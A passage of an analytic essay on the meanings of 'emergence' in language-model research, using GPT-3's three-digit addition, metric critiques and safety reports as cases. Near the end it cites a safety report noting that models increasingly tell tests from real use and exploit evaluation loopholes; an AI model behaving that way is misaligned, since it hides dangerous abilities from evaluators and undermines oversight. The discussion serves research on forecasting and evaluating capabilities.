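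Yudkowsky's charge is harder to answer if emergence means Chalmers's weak emergence, which excludes only what an observer expected. If we call an ability weakly emergent in this sense, we can predict how people will react to it but little else. Almost every ability of a trained network fits Gershenson's definition, though he could reply that the label only has to be useful to the person who applies it.

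A definition can pass this test without explaining anything. If addition is emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, a developer knows that the smaller models failed at it but not why the largest one succeeded. DragonGod's comparison of "emergent" with "recursive" is apt because both words classify something without explaining how it works.

### Six verdicts on three-digit addition

GPT-3's largest version could add three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, while its smaller versions almost never could. The definitions give these verdicts on that ability:

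| Definition | Emergent? | Reason | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedau | Plausibly | The only known way to find out which sums the network gets right is to run it | Proof that no short cut exists |
| Chalmers, weak | Yes for most people in 2020, less so now | Nothing in the design of the network or the training rule makes arithmetic an obvious result | A record of what informed people expected |
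| Chalmers, strong | No | Anyone with the code, parameters, prompt and random seed could calculate every token | None, if the hardware works as intended |
| Gershenson | Yes, if describing the network at both scales is useful | The network can add and no single parameter can | A rule for when derivability disqualifies a property |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, with reservations | Accuracy was near zero in small models and high in the largest | Models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, repeated training runs and a forecast made beforehand |
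| Krakauer and colleagues | Not shown | A score reveals nothing about coarse-grained variables inside the network | Such variables, and a test that the network uses them to add |

The verdicts depend on different facts. If OpenAI had trained only its largest model, Wei and colleagues' definition would give no verdict, because there would be no smaller models to compare with the largest. The other five verdicts would stay the same.

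The same discovery could support a claim of emergence under one definition and undermine it under another. Suppose researchers found a compact rule inside GPT-3 that let them predict its arithmetic answers, including its mistakes with carrying, without running the network. Krakauer and colleagues would then have the kind of evidence they ask for. Bedau would have to conclude that the ability had never been weakly emergent, because the rule provides a shortcut. If the rule predicted most answers but not the rare mistakes, he could still count the exact pattern of mistakes as weakly emergent.

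People who say only that GPT-3's addition is emergent could therefore disagree about what would prove them wrong. This supports Yudkowsky's advice to state what the word means, but it does not show that any of its meanings is empty.

### From "emergent" to "impossible to forecast"

Confusing these meanings can produce a bad argument about prediction:

1. Some abilities of language models are emergent.
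2. Emergent properties are unpredictable in principle.
3. Therefore nobody can forecast these abilities.

The first premise sounds true because readers think of abilities that small models lack and large ones have. The second sounds true because they think of Broad's emergent properties, which nobody could deduce from the parts. The argument needs one meaning throughout, and none of the obvious candidates works:

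| Meaning in both premises | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | True of some abilities | False. Snell and colleagues located the rise on MMLU using models that had not yet reached it |
| Chalmers, strong | False, because a program's outputs are deducible | True if "unpredictable" means "not deducible from the parts" |
| Bedau | Plausible | False. People can learn regularities by watching similar systems |

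"Unpredictable" also changes meaning. Broad was writing about deducing a whole's properties from its parts, whereas a developer who forecasts an ability mostly extrapolates from other models. Broad thought that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from its parts, but a chemist who has examined one sample can predict the properties of the next. So even strong emergence would not rule out forecasts based on experience.

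The second premise also goes beyond what anyone could know. In an online notebook on emergent properties, Cosma Shalizi points out that people can know only that they cannot predict something with their current abilities. Failed forecasts of a benchmark score are good evidence of the limits of existing methods, but a better method might still succeed.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) comes close to this argument. It compares new abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature, and then describes the exact scope and nature of new abilities as unpredictable. The analogy does not support that conclusion, because we can predict from the temperature when water will freeze. The relevant evidence for unpredictability is in the studies of language models that the paper also cites. Krakauer and colleagues add that temperature is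 a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for an enormous number of interdependent parameters, a body of text, or both. The analogy with freezing may suggest a single threshold when developers are changing many things at once.

### From "the metric made the jump" to "nothing to be surprised by"

People who doubt that the jumps are real can make a similar mistake. Their reasoning might run as follows:

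1. GPT-3's sudden gain in arithmetic appears under exact match and largely disappears under token edit distance.
2. The jump therefore comes from the metric, and the model improved gradually.
3. Gradual improvement is predictable.
4. Therefore the gain gives nobody a reason to be surprised.

The first step reports what Schaeffer and colleagues found, with the reservation that they had only four models. In the second, the meaning of "jump" changes from a steep part of a graph to a change inside the model. The experiment shows that a steep graph does not require a sudden change inside the model, but it does not rule one out.

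The third step mistakenly treats a smooth curve as a predictable one. A curve can look smooth once all the models exist even though nobody could have predicted it beforehand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas when it says token-level probability follows a "smooth, predictable power law".

Even a good forecast of the smooth quantity can leave the useful score very uncertain. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get 90% of tokens right, give or take five percentage points, and that an answer has ten tokens. If mistakes are independent, the share of fully correct answers is

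- 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% at the low end,
- 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35% in the middle,
- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% at the high end.

When an answer is L tokens long, a small proportional error in the forecast of per-token accuracy becomes about L times as large in the forecast of whole-answer accuracy. A developer who predicts per-token accuracy closely could therefore still badly misjudge how often the model will answer correctly.

In the last step, "surprised" might mean that a forecast failed or that something important happened. A fully predicted gain can still be important. If developers correctly forecast that their next model could break into hospital computers, hospitals would have as much reason to worry as if nobody had forecast it. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that a jump in exact-match scores alone does not establish a sudden change inside the model.

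### The case for keeping the word

Krakauer and colleagues give the best reason for keeping the word "emergence". They write that nobody yet knows which tasks models will master simply by growing and which require a qualitative change inside the network. A rise in score from 8% to 80% could come from either. To find out whether an ability is emergent in this sense, researchers have to examine the network. If they found a few internal variables that determine what a language model does, developers could monitor it more easily.

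The word also connects research in different fields. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) traces its use for neural networks back to the physicist John Hopfield, who suggested in 1982 that stable memories and categories might arise in networks of very simple units acting together. Krakauer and colleagues list this kind of memory among the accepted examples of emergence, because simple units that switch on above a threshold can together store information and correct errors in it. A physicist who studies such a network and a computer scientist who looks for the circuit behind an ability both compare a whole with its parts, so they have good reason to read each other's work.

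Wei and colleagues compare large models with small ones, so the connection is much looser in their case. It can also become too loose to be informative. Berti and colleagues say that Hopfield's observations cover all the computational tasks language models can perform, so Yudkowsky's complaint that the word "emergence" excludes nothing applies again.

Finally, the word has served as a warning. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) said that important behaviours tend to "emerge unpredictably" as companies invest more. It cited BIG-bench, where tasks followed such varied trends that forecasts in the style of scaling laws were unreliable. This was useful to anyone who assumed that every ability would improve as predictably as loss falls, but the warning came mostly from the word "unpredictably" rather than "emerge".

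### The case against it

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four meanings of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Two are close to opposites. Some researchers mean a property that a model was not explicitly trained to have, and others mean a property that it learned from its training data. Rogers and Luccioni suggest calling the second kind "learned properties".

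The other two meanings are Wei and colleagues' definition and a version of it that adds sharpness and unpredictability. Rogers and Luccioni object that smaller models can sometimes do the same tasks with extra help. A larger model may also do better only because it can absorb more training text that resembles the test. They think the transition would probably look smooth rather than sharp if researchers tested models between the usual sizes.

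Wei had replied to the last point that performance is still much more predictable on some tasks than on others. Developers could extrapolate some results from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but could not extrapolate others even from models trained with half. Rogers and Luccioni call this comparison unfair because the successful forecasts came from GPT-4's developers, who had chosen the target in advance and designed their training to scale predictably, while the failures came from BIG-bench tasks that nobody had planned for. The objection weakens the claim that some abilities are unpredictable by nature, but it does not help an evaluator much, because dangerous abilities may well be among those that nobody planned for.

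Rogers and Luccioni divide the remaining sense, abilities without explicit training, into two cases. If "emergent" means that the developers did not know the training data covered the task, then training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, ChatGPT's ability to produce plausible chess moves is unsurprising given how many game records are online. If the word means that the training data contained nothing the model could have learned the ability from, they know of no evidence that such properties exist. To find such evidence, researchers would have to search the training data for anything similar to the test, and no adequate method existed. A new test does not solve this problem, because its questions may closely resemble old ones.

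This is a strong argument against saying that an ability came from nowhere. GPT-3's ability to add would not fit that description, since its training text contained sums, even though OpenAI found very few of the test problems in it. But "learned" is not always a good replacement. GPT-3 learned both addition and trivia, and using the same word for both leaves out that the gain in addition was steep and the gain in trivia was not. A learned ability can also be emergent in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, if the network learned it by forming a compact internal method.

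Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless criticise how most researchers use the word. They write that very few features of language models have much to do with any technical sense of emergence, and that "learning", "inference", "compression" and perhaps "development" describe them adequately. They add that researchers who claim emergence usually assume the ability is new and general, does not depend on memorised data or other short cuts, is absent from simpler models, and was unexpected given the model's data and size. They think nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

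Rogers and Luccioni also worry that talk of emergent properties harms research by helping to make theories of language and thought seem irrelevant. They argue that this is dangerous for engineers too, because it suggests that nobody can or need specify when a model is safe to use. Their evidence for this effect is mostly their own observation of the field. De Wynter (2025) offers broader evidence of careless claims in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, which reviewed more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing number of claims about reasoning made without human evaluation. This suggests that banning "emergent" would not do much good by itself, since researchers can make loose claims about reasoning too.

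### How safety and policy documents describe the risk

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) names "the unpredictable emergence of powerful new capabilities" as one of the most significant risks in AI development. A model that suddenly gains a dangerous skill is harder to contain than one that improves predictably. The proposed remedy is to find the loss at which each class of abilities tends to appear, so that developers can prepare tests before a training run reaches it. The plan is sensible, but such thresholds do not carry over directly between models trained on different text. It also shows that safety researchers do not need to define emergence as unpredictable, since they want to forecast emergent abilities. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an ability that a simple extrapolation predicted would not count as emergent.

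The most official document on the subject takes a broader view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote for governments, with advice from a panel whose members more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated. The report mentions "emergent capabilities", with the addition of large numbers as an example, and notes that experts disagree about them. But its summary of the main developments since 2025 describes several other ways in which an ability can catch people out:

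- **Tests can miss it.** Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.
- **It can come from later improvements.** Gains increasingly result from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power for each answer.
- **Tests can be inconclusive.** In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

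None of these requires a jump, and a graph of benchmark scores against model size might show none of them. The companies acted because their tests could not rule out a danger, whether or not the ability had appeared suddenly. A policy that applied only to emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues define them would miss such cases.

Bengio and colleagues also focus on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A risk can be emerging in this sense even if the ability behind it improved slowly and everyone expected it to. Readers of both their report and the research literature could easily confuse "emerging" with "emergent".

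### Plainer terms

Most of the warnings become clearer if the writer names the problem directly, because each problem calls for a different precaution:

| Term | Meaning | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | The score rises steeply over a small increase in model scale | Test more models and more points during training |
| Unforecast | Nobody predicted the gain, or the predictions were wrong | Record forecasts in advance, and test every new model whatever the trend suggests |
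| Untrained-for | Developers did not set out to produce the ability | Test for abilities outside the intended uses, and search the training data |
| Undetected | The model already had the ability, but testers missed it | Try other prompts, tools and further training |

Each of these terms can apply without the others. GPT-3's ability to add improved greatly between the model sizes that OpenAI tested, though nobody knows how sharp the gain was at the sizes in between. The gain was apparently unforecast, since nobody seems to have published a prediction of it. It was untrained-for only in the sense that OpenAI did not train the model specifically to add. A test of 200 problems could easily have left the ability undetected in smaller models.

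Deleting the word "emergence", as in Yudkowsky's test, removes information from some of the documents' claims but not others. "The unpredictable appearance of powerful new capabilities" is as clear a warning as the original phrase with "emergence", because "unpredictable" and "powerful" describe what developers should prepare for. The advice in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* is also just as clear without the word. But if Krakauer and colleagues deleted "emergent" from a claim that a network has an emergent ability to add, they would no longer be saying that it adds using a few coarse-grained variables, which none of the four plain terms conveys. They could instead write "the network has formed a compact method of addition", which is longer but describes what other researchers should look for.
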